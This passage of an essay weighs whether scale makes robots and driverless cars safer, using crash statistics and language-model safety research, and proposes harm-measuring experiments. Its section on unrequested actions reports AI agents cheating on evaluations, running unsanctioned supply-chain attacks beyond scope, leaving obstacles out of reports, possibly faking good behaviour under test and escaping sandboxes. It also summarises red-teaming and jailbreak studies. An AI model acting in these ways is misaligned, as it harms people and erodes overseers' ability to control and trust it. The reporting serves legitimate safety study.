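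They also fitted a floor to the failures. This isn't necessarily a floor on collisions, because two careful drivers can cover different distances in 30 seconds and no model could match both.

The test runs were also chosen for interesting situations, so the failure rate does not apply to ordinary driving. Because model size and data grew together, their separate effects on closed-loop failures are unknown. The researchers add that they tested too narrow a range of compute to establish that failures follow a power law.

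Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* says only that the advances it describes "hold the potential to further enhance the safety of AVs". It makes stronger claims about performance, arguing that its closed-loop results suggest more data and computing can improve real-world driving, and that the findings carry over to similar planning tasks in robotics.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

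Before driverless services had driven enough miles to compare, people often judged self-driving cars by disengagements, when a safety driver took over or the system handed back control. As with robot interventions, the count depends on the supervisor as well as the policy. It also depends on where a company tests, since quiet suburban roads lower the count and difficult places raise it. A team that moves its cars downtown because its software has improved may therefore report more disengagements.

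Crash rates under supervision have a related problem, because safety drivers prevent some of the crashes that the software would have caused. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) analysed 168 crashes during testing from 2015 to 2019. In about half of them, the automated car was stopped or slowing down. Waymo had 15 crashes per million miles, and Cruise had 67. The paper warns that neither rate shows how safe the software was by itself. The difference between Waymo's 15 and its current 0.67 doesn't measure progress either, because the older figure includes minor bumps and the newer one counts only crashes with injuries.

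A company's driverless cars can have a very different crash rate from supervised automated cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that supervised automated cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human Uber drivers. Without a safety driver, Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than the human benchmark, and Cruise's had a much higher one. Cruise later shut down its driverless programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Both companies relied heavily on learned models, so learning from many miles of driving does not by itself make a fleet safer than people.

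Simulation can estimate some of the collisions that safety drivers prevent. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) combines the actual collisions from 6.1 million supervised miles with collisions that a simulation predicted would have occurred if the safety driver had not taken over. This combined count is a better measure than disengagements because it excludes harmless disengagements. Its accuracy depends on how well the simulator predicts what the car and the people around it would have done next.

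### Tesla's more learned system

Tesla's driving software would be a better test of the scale argument. Its Full Self-Driving system relies on cameras, and Tesla's release notes for version 12 describe one network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. This is much closer to a generalist robot policy than a planner that receives a ready-made list of nearby road users. Tesla also gets a huge amount of data from customers' cars.

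Unfortunately, Tesla's safety figures are much harder to interpret than Waymo's.

| | Waymo's driverless cars | Tesla's supervised driving |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Nobody in the driver's seat, though staff can help remotely | The driver must watch the road and take over when needed |
| Roads compared | City streets, excluding freeways | Wherever drivers switch the system on |
| Crashes counted | Any injury, any airbag or any serious injury | Crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint |
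| Comparison | All human drivers in the same areas | Teslas without the system switched on |
| Exposure | Miles for each city | Average miles between crashes |

Road type alone can make a driver-assistance system appear to prevent crashes. Suppose Teslas crash 0.5 times per million miles on freeways and twice per million on city streets, whether or not the system is on. If freeways account for 90% of the miles driven with the system on but only 30% of the miles driven with it off, the overall rates are 0.65 and 1.55 crashes per million miles. The rate is 58% lower with the system on, even though the system prevents no crashes.

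In January 2023, Tesla also revised past results in its quarterly reports on Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, to remove some double counting and exclude crashes below its threshold. The revision merged two groups of cars driven without Autopilot, those with and without active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall (2023), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, found that the revisions mostly affected the group without active features. This is odd because earlier research found that drivers usually leave most of those features on. A trend calculated across the revision could therefore come from changes in how Tesla compiled the data.

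Even a reliable fall in Tesla's crash rate would reflect both the driver and the software. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch the road less. This inattention could hide the software's improvement, or make a supervised system more dangerous when it fails.

Tesla's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, could eventually provide clearer evidence. But federal rules require companies to report crashes, not mileage. IIHS says that companies other than Waymo do not volunteer their driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash. Some of Tesla's robotaxi rides also had an employee in the car to supervise, and those miles should be counted separately.

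### Explanations other than scale

Waymo's advantage over human drivers has many possible causes besides data and model size:

- **Sensors and maps.** Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as radar and cameras. They also have detailed maps. Even the smallest model in the scaling study received the road layout and the positions and speeds of other road users, so it did not have to learn to find a pedestrian in an image.
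- **Restricted routes.** Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and its current cities have little snow. The safety comparison also leaves out freeways, and Waymo paused freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites.
- **Remote help.** A car can ask a person for information when it meets something confusing. Waymo says that this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely.
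- **Collision checks.** Waymo has described a backup system that watches for imminent collisions separately from the main driving software. It is a safety layer of the kind that some robot makers want to add.
- **Simulation and release rules.** Before Waymo releases new software, it tests it against fixed safety criteria. When it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, its software avoided every crash in the role of the driver who started it, and 82% in the role of the other driver.
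- **Consistent driving.** Waymo designs its cars to follow speed limits, and they don't get drunk or sleepy. These advantages do not grow with the size of the model.

Waymo's crash records count real injuries, but they cannot be used to separate the effect of the driving model from the effects of the sensors, routes, remote staff and safety checks, because Waymo uses them all together. To isolate scale, the company would have to change only the driving model and keep everything else fixed. The scaling study does this in simulation, where the rule for choosing a path contained no explicit collision check. It is therefore the best evidence here that scale itself improves driving, though its results count collisions together with other failures.

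Advocates of scale can fairly reply that learning still matters alongside the other protections. A map cannot show where a cyclist will be in three seconds, so the vehicle has to predict it, and prediction is what improved in the scaling study. Waymo has grown to nearly four million driverless miles a week without a visible rise in its injury rate relative to human drivers. If its fleet had kept meeting situations it could not handle, that rate would probably have risen as the fleet spread. This is good evidence that a learned system can remain safe during rapid growth if it keeps its other protections.

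### What carries over to robots

Harmful contact is easier to identify for cars than for household robots, because a car should touch nothing except the road and almost any other contact is worth recording. A household robot has to touch things all day, and its sensors may not distinguish a firm push on a drawer from a push that cracks it. A robot company would need to record forces and inspect objects to produce even the basic counts that car companies get from crash reports.

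Lanes, signals and traffic laws also make movement on roads more predictable, and most people try to stay out of a car's way. A toddler in a kitchen follows no such rules and may reach for a robot's gripper because it is moving. The models in Waymo's study also planned movement across a flat surface for one kind of vehicle, while a humanoid has to control dozens of joints as well as the objects it carries. Prediction error may well fall with scale in both cases, as Generalist's results suggest, but we cannot use the driving results to estimate how quickly collisions in a kitchen would fall.

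One smaller result may apply more directly to robots. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a model could learn to drive partly from observations of other road users, with ten observed miles helping about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations. This supports companies' hopes of teaching robots from videos of people. But Waymo's own cars recorded all the observations with the same sensors, and learning to drive from other cars is easier than learning to control a robot arm from human hands.

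Robots have also operated for far less time than automated vehicles. The recordings in Waymo's scaling study average about 12.5 miles per hour. At that speed, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would take about 22 million hours, roughly 17,000 times the running time that Figure reports for its robot at BMW. The example fleet of 100 household robots would need almost 110 years to accumulate that many hours. Yet even with that much driving, Waymo's public data show no clear trend in injuries from one period to the next.

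Finally, household robots have no common human benchmark. States record how many crashes human drivers have and how far they drive, but nobody keeps a similar record of how many plates people break per hour of washing up. Hospitals record kitchen injuries but not the hours people spend cooking. A robot maker could create a benchmark for scuffs and breakages by paying people to do the same tasks in the same homes and counting what they damage. A benchmark for serious injuries would take far too many hours of work. The company could still compare each new policy with the last one, which would test the effect of scale more directly than comparing robots with people.

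## What scale has done to harmful behaviour in language models

Language models also provide a test of the scale argument outside robotics. In some respects the test is cleaner than the one cars provide, because researchers can train the same design at several sizes and try each version thousands of times without endangering anyone. Language models are also more closely related to robot policies than cars are. VLAs may inherit faults as well as knowledge from their pretrained backbones, and the scaling argument itself came from language models.

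This section distinguishes three kinds of harm. In misuse, a person tries to get something harmful from the model. An ordinary error is a bad answer to a harmless request. In an unrequested action, the model does something harmful that nobody asked for while working on a permitted task. The best-known safety results for language models are about misuse, whereas a robot that clips a wine glass has usually made an ordinary error.

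### Misuse

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had people try to provoke harmful output from models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They prepared each size in four ways:

- a plain model that had only learned to predict text
- the same model with written instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model with rejection sampling, which drafts several answers and passes on those that a separate network scores as least harmful
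- a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the kinds of answer that people prefer more likely

Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. A 19-fold increase in parameters made no clear difference to the others. Scale made one kind of safety training work better but did not make models resist misuse by itself, which counts against the claim that scale is sufficient and in favour of combining it with explicit safety training.

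Rejection sampling is just as interesting for robotics, because the scoring network acts as a safety layer. The models that used it were the hardest to attack at every size, but often because they gave evasive answers, much as a robot can be safe by doing nothing.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) covers a much wider range of model sizes, from about ten million to more than ten billion parameters. Howe and colleagues mostly used classification tasks, such as spotting spam, and had a program alter the input until the model got it wrong. They warn that tests with a fixed attack effort and a handful of model sizes support only limited conclusions, because more effort can change the result, so they also varied the attacker's computing power.

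Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust to attacks. Adversarial training adds successful attacks to the training data along with the correct answers. Larger models learned from fewer of these examples, but each example took more computation to process, so they needed more computation overall. At every size tested, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did, although the trends suggest that large models with adversarial training could eventually reverse this.

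Companies have since adopted adversarial training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against an automated attacker, partly to help it resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material. In OpenAI's own test, the success rate of such attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about 18-fold. For attacks from an outside company, Gray Swan, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or about threefold. The two measures differ, but a model may well do best against attacks like those it trained on. A robot trained on one set of staged hazards could likewise do worse on other kinds.

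Safeguards against misuse have also improved in government tests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system tested remained vulnerable. The release attributes the increase to better safeguards and does not mention model size.

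These results apply most directly to dangerous instructions, which π0 also learned to refuse from explicit examples. They apply less well to accidents, because no one in an ordinary kitchen is trying to make the robot fail. A robot that a determined attacker could always fool might still have very few accidents in normal use.

### Ordinary errors

McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, which produced 11 datasets. In one, the model was told to end a famous saying with an unusual word, but larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. McKenzie identifies four likely causes. A model may repeat memorised text instead of following the instruction, imitate bad patterns in its training data, or solve an easier task that resembles the real one. Correct but misleading examples in the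 prompt can also cause errors.

Robots could make similar mistakes. If nearly every demonstration ends with the arm moving straight to the sink, a model that has learned this habit well may follow it even when a hand is in the way.

The contest shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) looked for the effect in standard benchmarks, using four families of open models. Larger models did worse on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On those problems, Llama models with 70 to 405 billion parameters scored 41% to 54%, compared with 48% to 68% for models with 2 to 13 billion. Larger models probably did worse on some of these problems by chance, which would exaggerate the gap. As the title indicates, limiting the length of the answers reversed the ranking, so the larger models could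 apparently solve more of these problems than they did without the limit.

Many of the contest's trends later reversed too. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested models of up to 540 billion parameters and found that on six of the 11 tasks, performance first fell and then rose as models grew. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the tasks showed a steady decline.

This gives advocates of scale some support, but a U-shaped curve is awkward for robot makers. Many current robot policies have between two and seven billion parameters, so they could be in the range where performance gets worse with size, and far too small to reach the recovery. McKenzie also found that performance on some tasks improves with size and then gets worse, so a fall in collisions among small policies might not continue in larger ones.

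Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate on some tasks, as *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes. A robot that reasons before it moves will therefore not always be safer if it reasons for longer.

### Safety scores that follow capability

When a safety score rises with model size, the test may be measuring little more than general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues checked for this across dozens of models. They combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. If $d_m$ is the difference between model $m$'s two ranks and there are $M$ models without ties, the rank correlation is

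$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, correlated strongly with both capability and training computation. Resistance to deliberate attacks followed capability much less closely. The researchers worry that companies can present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

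For robots, a strong correlation between competence and safety would be good news. If collisions fall whenever competence rises, people near the robot benefit whatever the company calls the improvement, and the advocates of scale are right about that kind of harm. Among the four policies that Lyu and colleagues tested, the more successful ones were always unsafe less often, which gives a $\rho$ of 1, though four policies would line up this way by chance once in 24 times. In the kitchens that Fan and colleagues used, safety hardly changed as success rose. Robot makers should look hardest for harms of this second kind, because ordinary progress probably won't fix them.

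### Unrequested actions

Language models increasingly work as agents that run commands, browse websites and send messages over long periods. Agents resemble robots more than chatbots do, because their actions can take effect before anyone checks them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to break the rules of its cybersecurity tests, and that the rate of cheating showed no clear trend as capability rose. AISI concludes that the way a company trains its model matters a great deal. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI adds that harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed constant, because a more capable model can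 do more damage each time. A faster robot can also do more damage each time it acts unsafely.

Another AISI test found a sharp rise between model generations. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The rules named the machines in scope. They generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Other language models simulated every response, so no real system was at risk, and the classifiers that normally block such activity were off.

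The researchers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. The article calls these completed attacks, but the count includes attempts that the software's simulated owner blocked. Some of the rise may also reflect greater ability, because models often got stuck while creating a fake account, and a less capable model that stalls there looks safer. Weak policies in *RedVLA* may similarly never have reached the hazard.

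Astra acted against out-of-scope targets far less often when given a clearer rule. In the ten scenarios where it had done so most often, the rate fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when the instructions added that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs. Asking before a risky action will likewise not make a household robot safer if nobody is there to answer.

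OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result, with Astra behaving much better than Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attacked a planted service outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get around a warning or access limit | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: unintended harm in a workplace task | 18.8% | 3.4% |
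| OpenAI: the same, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

For the last row, OpenAI took real tasks from its staff and had each model continue from the same point with simulated tools. A flag counted as serious if a reasonable user would not have expected the behaviour and would have strongly objected to it. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the fall is about 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

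This is good evidence that harmful behaviour can fall substantially between model generations, but not that size caused the fall. OpenAI attributes it to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to how it grades the model's behaviour. It also explicitly trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions.

AISI's test and OpenAI's planted-service test both used hard security challenges but ranked the two models in opposite orders. One possible reason is that Astra suspected a test more often than Sol did, which could make it look worse than it is in one study and better in another. In the replayed tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the attacks, since a model might see no harm in attacking a simulated victim. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are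 dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that Astra is faking good behaviour in OpenAI's tests.

Neither explanation is established. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, though a model may notice a test without writing that down. In an earlier round of AISI's test, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs. The rate rose after AISI made the simulation more realistic, which is hard to explain if Astra attacked only when it recognised the simulation. But the two rounds may have counted different things. Agents have also misbehaved outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test.

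The improvement did not continue in later OpenAI models. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and prone to exceeding its authorised scope. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also found that the newer model had become less resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and adjusted it before release. A robot maker likewise can't assume that a new policy is at least as safe as the last one.

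A robot would do something comparable if it forced open a locked cupboard to finish its task, or pushed somebody's hand out of the way. Current VLAs probably don't plan this way, so when one rams a drawer, the cause is more likely clumsiness. The agent results apply more directly to the planning models that some companies place above the VLA. As those models get better at finding ways around obstacles, some of the ways they find may be harmful.

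### Where the comparison breaks down

A checker can screen a chatbot's answer before the user reads it, and the text contains most of the information needed to judge it. A robot's commands contain much less, because the same command to pull a drawer can produce a gentle tug or a violent jerk, depending on whether the drawer sticks. Rejection sampling is therefore harder to use on a robot, since the scoring network would have to predict what each possible motion will touch, and how hard, in the fraction of a second before the robot moves. Refusal is also harder, because a robot that stops while carrying a pan of boiling water still has to put it down, whereas a chatbot that declines a request leaves everything as it was.

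Language models also have far more examples of harm to learn from than robot policies do. The web is full of descriptions of accidents and crimes, and of people objecting to them. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 typed attacks on language models. Running the same number of two-minute trials on one robot would take 54 days around the clock, not counting the time to clear up after each trial.

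Serious misbehaviour is also easier to count in language models than in robots. Suppose a robot company ran 54,218 two-minute household tasks, as many as OpenAI replayed. At the rate assumed earlier, one harm in 10,000 hours, it would expect about 0.2 harms, whereas OpenAI found 73 serious flags for the older model alone. OpenAI could therefore detect a halving of the rate in a single study. The robot company also cannot return a real kitchen to exactly the same state for each policy.

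Most harmful text does damage only if somebody acts on it, so the company running the model has a chance to block it first. Agents have narrowed this difference between language models and robots, since nobody can recall leaked private data, but a backup can undo many of their other mistakes. Nobody can undo the damage when a robot crushes a finger, so an error rate that people tolerate in a chatbot could be far too high for a robot. Most of the language-model results concern failures in at least a few per cent of difficult tests, and they provide little evidence about whether scale can reduce injuries to one in a million tasks.

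Robot makers can physically limit the worst outcome, as 1X does with its low-energy drive. Language models have no equivalent, although a sandbox can limit what an agent can reach. Agents have already escaped from some sandboxes.

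## Studies that could settle the question

Nobody seems to have published a robot equivalent of the language-model scaling experiments that deliberately varies scale and counts harm on real hardware. A large laboratory or a group of universities could run one now if it staged hazards instead of waiting for them. Measuring injuries in daily use would also require records that only companies hold.

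### One robot and 27 policies

The closest precedent for such an experiment is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at Toyota Research Institute. The team kept the architecture fixed, pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and ran 1,800 blind, randomised trials on real robots. Performance rose predictably with the amount and diversity of pretraining data. The team measured task success and progress but did not measure harm.

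A version that measures harm could use one type of robot arm and one architecture, with these settings:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20, 200 and 2,000 hours |
| Model size | 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters |
| Share of demonstrations with a staged hazard | 0.1%, 1% and 10% |
| Safety layer | Off and on |

The first three rows give 27 policies to train, and testing each with and without the layer gives 54 conditions. With 20 trials of each of ten household tasks in every condition, the experiment needs 10,800 trials.

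Every policy should start from the same family of backbones, with no earlier robot training. The smaller datasets should be random samples of the largest one, so that the mix of tasks stays the same. In the hazard demonstrations, the operator responds safely to an obstacle such as a dummy hand or a glass. Half of the test hazards should be of kinds absent from the demonstrations, because advocates of scale expect broad experience to help policies handle unfamiliar situations.

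If the share of hazards stays fixed, ten times as much data also contains ten times as many hazard examples. The settings above can separate the two effects. For example, 20 hours with 10% hazards, 200 hours with 1% and 2,000 hours with 0.1% all contain two hours of hazards. If $r$ is the number of unsafe actions per task, the researchers could fit

$$\ln r = \beta_0 + \beta_D\log_{10}D + \beta_N\log_{10}N + \beta_H\log_{10}H + \beta_S S$$

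where $D$ is hours of data, $N$ is the number of parameters, $H$ is the share of hazards, and $S$ is 1 with the safety layer on and 0 with it off. A $\beta_D$ of −0.69 would mean that unsafe actions halve with every tenfold increase in data. If only the number of hazard examples matters, $\beta_D$ and $\beta_H$ will be equal. If $\beta_D$ is more negative, ordinary demonstrations help too. The straight-line formula cannot show a floor, so the researchers should also check whether the fall slows between the second and third data amounts.

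In the main trials, every policy should have the same speed limit and the same delay between image and action. Otherwise a large model might hit more things only because it responds later. The researchers should repeat some conditions with each model's natural delay and at the speed customers would use.

The Toyota team aimed for success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. Testers could similarly run pilot trials to find hazard positions that cause a mid-sized policy to hit something about a third of the time, then use those positions for every policy. With the layer off, they would run 1,800 trials for each data amount. That gives about a 90% chance of detecting a drop in the collision rate from 33% to 28%, although differences between training runs would lower that chance.

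### Measuring harm without knowing the model

Studies should use force sensors in the dummy hand and on the fragile objects to determine whether a contact exceeded a limit, because video alone is not good enough. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested whether vision-language models could recognise current and imminent collisions from images. The best model scored 56% on a measure that penalises both missed collisions and false alarms, and an expert human scored only 74% on the same clips. After each trial, someone who doesn't know which policy ran should inspect the objects for damage.

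The testers also need a fixed rule for stopping a trial, such as cutting the motion automatically when the force exceeds a threshold. If operators stop trials whenever they feel nervous, the experiment will undercount the harm.

The researchers should publish their definitions, limits and analysis plan before the first trial. Pham treats the choice of collision-detection method as something that can affect reported results, so they should choose one before seeing the data. An outsider should also check the training code, because the Toyota team discovered an error in how it had scaled its pretraining data only after finishing the evaluations.

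### Results that would decide between the claims

The practical claim needs a numerical target. Suppose harm has to fall 100-fold and the company can collect at most 1,000 times as much data. That allows three tenfold increases in data, so each has to cut harm by a factor of $100^{1/3}$, or about 4.6.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Unsafe actions per task fall with scale | With speed fixed and the layer off, contacts and damage both fall as data or model size grows | The results rule out even a 20% fall across the whole range, or contacts become rarer but damage rises |
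| (b) They fall fast enough to matter | At customers' speeds, harm per hour falls at least 4.6-fold with each tenfold increase in data, and fleet records also show a steep fall | Harm falls more slowly, or falls per task but not per hour |
| (c) No explicit safety training or layer is needed | With the fewest hazard examples and no layer, every grade of harm stays below a limit set in advance, in the experiment and in fleets | Harm levels off above the limit, or stays above it for unfamiliar hazards |

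The experiment could refute claim (c) but not prove it. Even if the largest policy trained on the most data and the fewest hazard examples hit nothing in its 200 trials without the layer, its true collision rate near hazards could still be 1.5%.

Unsafe contacts can become less frequent but more severe. Suppose contacts above the limit fall from 30 to 15 per 1,000 tasks, but the share of these that break something rises from 10% to 30%. Damaging contacts would then rise from 3 to 4.5 per 1,000 tasks. This result would support claim (a) for contact but count against it for damage. A company that reported only contacts could still say that its robot had become twice as safe.

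Researchers can avoid relying on a single force limit by publishing, for every force $F$, the share of tasks in which the peak force exceeded $F$. If the larger model has a lower share at every force, it is safer by this measure whatever limit is chosen. If the two models' curves cross, which one is safer depends on how many light bumps someone would accept to avoid one hard blow. A single harm score would hide that trade-off in its weights, so researchers who use one have to include the weights in their published plan.

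### A record of harm for a whole fleet

Staged trials cannot give everyday rates of harm, so companies would also need to keep a fleet record with the following entries:

| Entry | What the company should record |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Hours and tasks for each software version, robot type and speed setting |
| Harms | Contacts above a limit, damage and injuries, counted separately |
| Near misses | Every pass within a fixed distance of a person above a fixed speed |
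| Interventions | The reason, the robot's speed, its distance from people, and whether the supervisor was in the room |
| Operating conditions | The task, kind of building, lighting, and whether children or pets were present |
| Safety layer | What the policy commanded and what the robot actually did |

Companies could make the record far more informative by choosing at random which robots get each new version first, so that the old and new versions work in similar homes during the same weeks. If robots cause one harm per 10,000 hours, detecting a halving of that rate takes about 460,000 hours for each version, as calculated earlier. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year each, split equally between the versions, would reach that total in less than three weeks.

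An independent auditor should see the company's raw logs, not just its totals, and compare them with customers' complaints. Suppose the company logs 40 harms, customers report 30, and 20 appear on both lists. If harms are logged and reported independently, the total is about 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, so about 10 are on neither list. This estimate will be too low if some kinds of harm, such as small scratches, tend to be missing from both lists, so the auditor should also inspect some homes chosen at random.

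Data on this scale may not be available for some time. Koetsier reports that Erikk Cass of iMerit thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in data infrastructure. iMerit sells data services, so Cass has a commercial interest in making this claim.

### Reporting duties and standards

Existing reporting duties mostly cover serious individual events. In the United States, employers must report work-related deaths, amputations, losses of an eye and hospital admissions to the safety regulator, and makers of consumer products must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. The European Union's product safety rules require makers to report accidents that kill or seriously harm someone. These duties also apply to robots, but they do not require makers to report how many hours their robots worked, so regulators cannot use the reports to calculate a harm rate. Most driverless-car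 crash reports are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Standards work concentrates on how a robot should be designed. IEEE (2025) says the current framework was not designed for humanoids, because most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stay upright without active control. The planned ISO 25785-1 would fill part of this gap. In its proposal, ISO justifies the project by saying that the factory-robot standards omit the risks of mobility and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots.

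ISO's committee draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it excludes household robots. Its published scope addresses hazards during intended use and foreseeable misuse but does not mention fleet records or harm rates. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028.

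ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), a Serbian project page for the same standard, links it to the EU's Machinery Regulation but does not yet mark it as harmonised with that law. ANSI describes a new American standard, R15.08-3-2026, that sets out what users of industrial mobile robots must do to operate them safely. A duty to log harms and operating hours would fit well in that standard, at least for workplaces. Design standards can't replace such records, because a robot can meet every design requirement on the day of sale and still become less safe after a software update.

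### Shared robots and checked simulators

Evaluation networks could run many of the trials. In *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), up to 30 full-time operators tested policies in homes, offices, factories and other places. In 41 days, they made 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites. For each comparison, they ran two policies one after the other in the same set-up. That is 11,398 runs, slightly more than the proposed experiment needs.

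However, the network's scoring would have to change. In a second set of tests, which gave every policy the same 100 demonstrations per task, operators could stop a run that risked damage, but the run was then scored as an ordinary failure with no progress. Operators abandoned two series of trials for safety reasons, one after a single run and the other after nine. Both series have a published score of zero, the same score a robot would get if it never moved.

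Nguyen and colleagues also found that rankings agreed only weakly across types of robot. A result from one arm may not hold for another, so researchers should repeat the most important conditions on a second robot. A humanoid version would be premature because no policy completed any of Nguyen and colleagues' five humanoid tasks.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, built an earlier network across seven universities. Before a new policy joins, a trained evaluator tries it in a few scenes, ready to intervene if it might damage the robot. This screening is sensible, but it removes the most dangerous policies, so harm rates from the network would be too low. They also say that their design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. The network would therefore be better suited to a later check in varied surroundings than to the main experiment.

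As an easy first step, people could rescore the 4,284 recorded runs for visible collisions and damage. At two minutes a run, watching them all would take about 143 hours. Hard and gentle contacts can look alike on video, so rescoring would give only a rough comparison of success and harm.

Simulation could help researchers choose which conditions to test on real robots. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns short videos of a real place into a simulated scene, usually with less than 20 minutes of human work. Across six environments, policies' progress in simulation and on real robots had an average correlation of 0.9. But nearly all of the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, even though they ranged from poor to good on real robots. Collision results from benchmarks built on LIBERO therefore need checking on real robots too.

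Jain and colleagues checked progress on tasks with rigid objects but did not check forces or damage, and they say that complex contact remains difficult to simulate. Researchers would have to validate a simulator's collision rates separately. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that distinguishing two correlations that differ by 0.1 requires about 457 pairs of real and simulated trials.

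Video models may be more useful for finding hazards to stage in physical tests. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues edited dangers into images of ordinary scenes, then used a video model to predict what a policy would do. In one prediction, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. Both behaviours also occurred when the researchers recreated the scenes with real props. The predictions lasted only eight seconds and sometimes showed objects appearing from nowhere, so they can suggest tests but cannot establish how often a policy causes harm.

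### Feasibility and cost

The cheapest useful study would train one model design at several sizes on the *LIBERO-Safety* demonstrations and count collisions in simulation. It would need no physical robots and would provide the missing evidence on how model size affects safety.

The physical experiment is also feasible. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites an evaluation with more than 2,500 runs that took over 100 hours of human labour. Trials with dummy hands and breakable objects would be slower, but at ten minutes each, 10,800 of them would take 1,800 hours, less than a fifth of the 10,000 free hours that Nguyen and colleagues have pledged to academic partners.

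A rough budget, using assumed prices, looks like this:

- **Trials:** 1,800 hours at $40 an hour would cost $72,000.
- **Demonstrations:** 2,000 recorded hours, with two paid hours for each, would cost $160,000.
- **Training:** 27 policies at 1,000 processor-hours each and $3 an hour would cost $81,000.

The total is about $313,000, not counting robots, sensors, broken objects and researchers' salaries. The true figure could easily be two or three times as high, but it would still be small compared with what companies spend on training data.

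Companies could fairly object that 2,000 hours is less than 1% of the data behind Generalist's models. Extending the experiment to that scale would require the companies' recordings, but a company could keep its recordings private by training the policies itself and letting outsiders test them without seeing the models. Atreya and colleagues already make this possible by having developers host policies on their own servers. They found the connection delay negligible for stationary tasks, but tests with a moving hand would need the model to run beside the robot.
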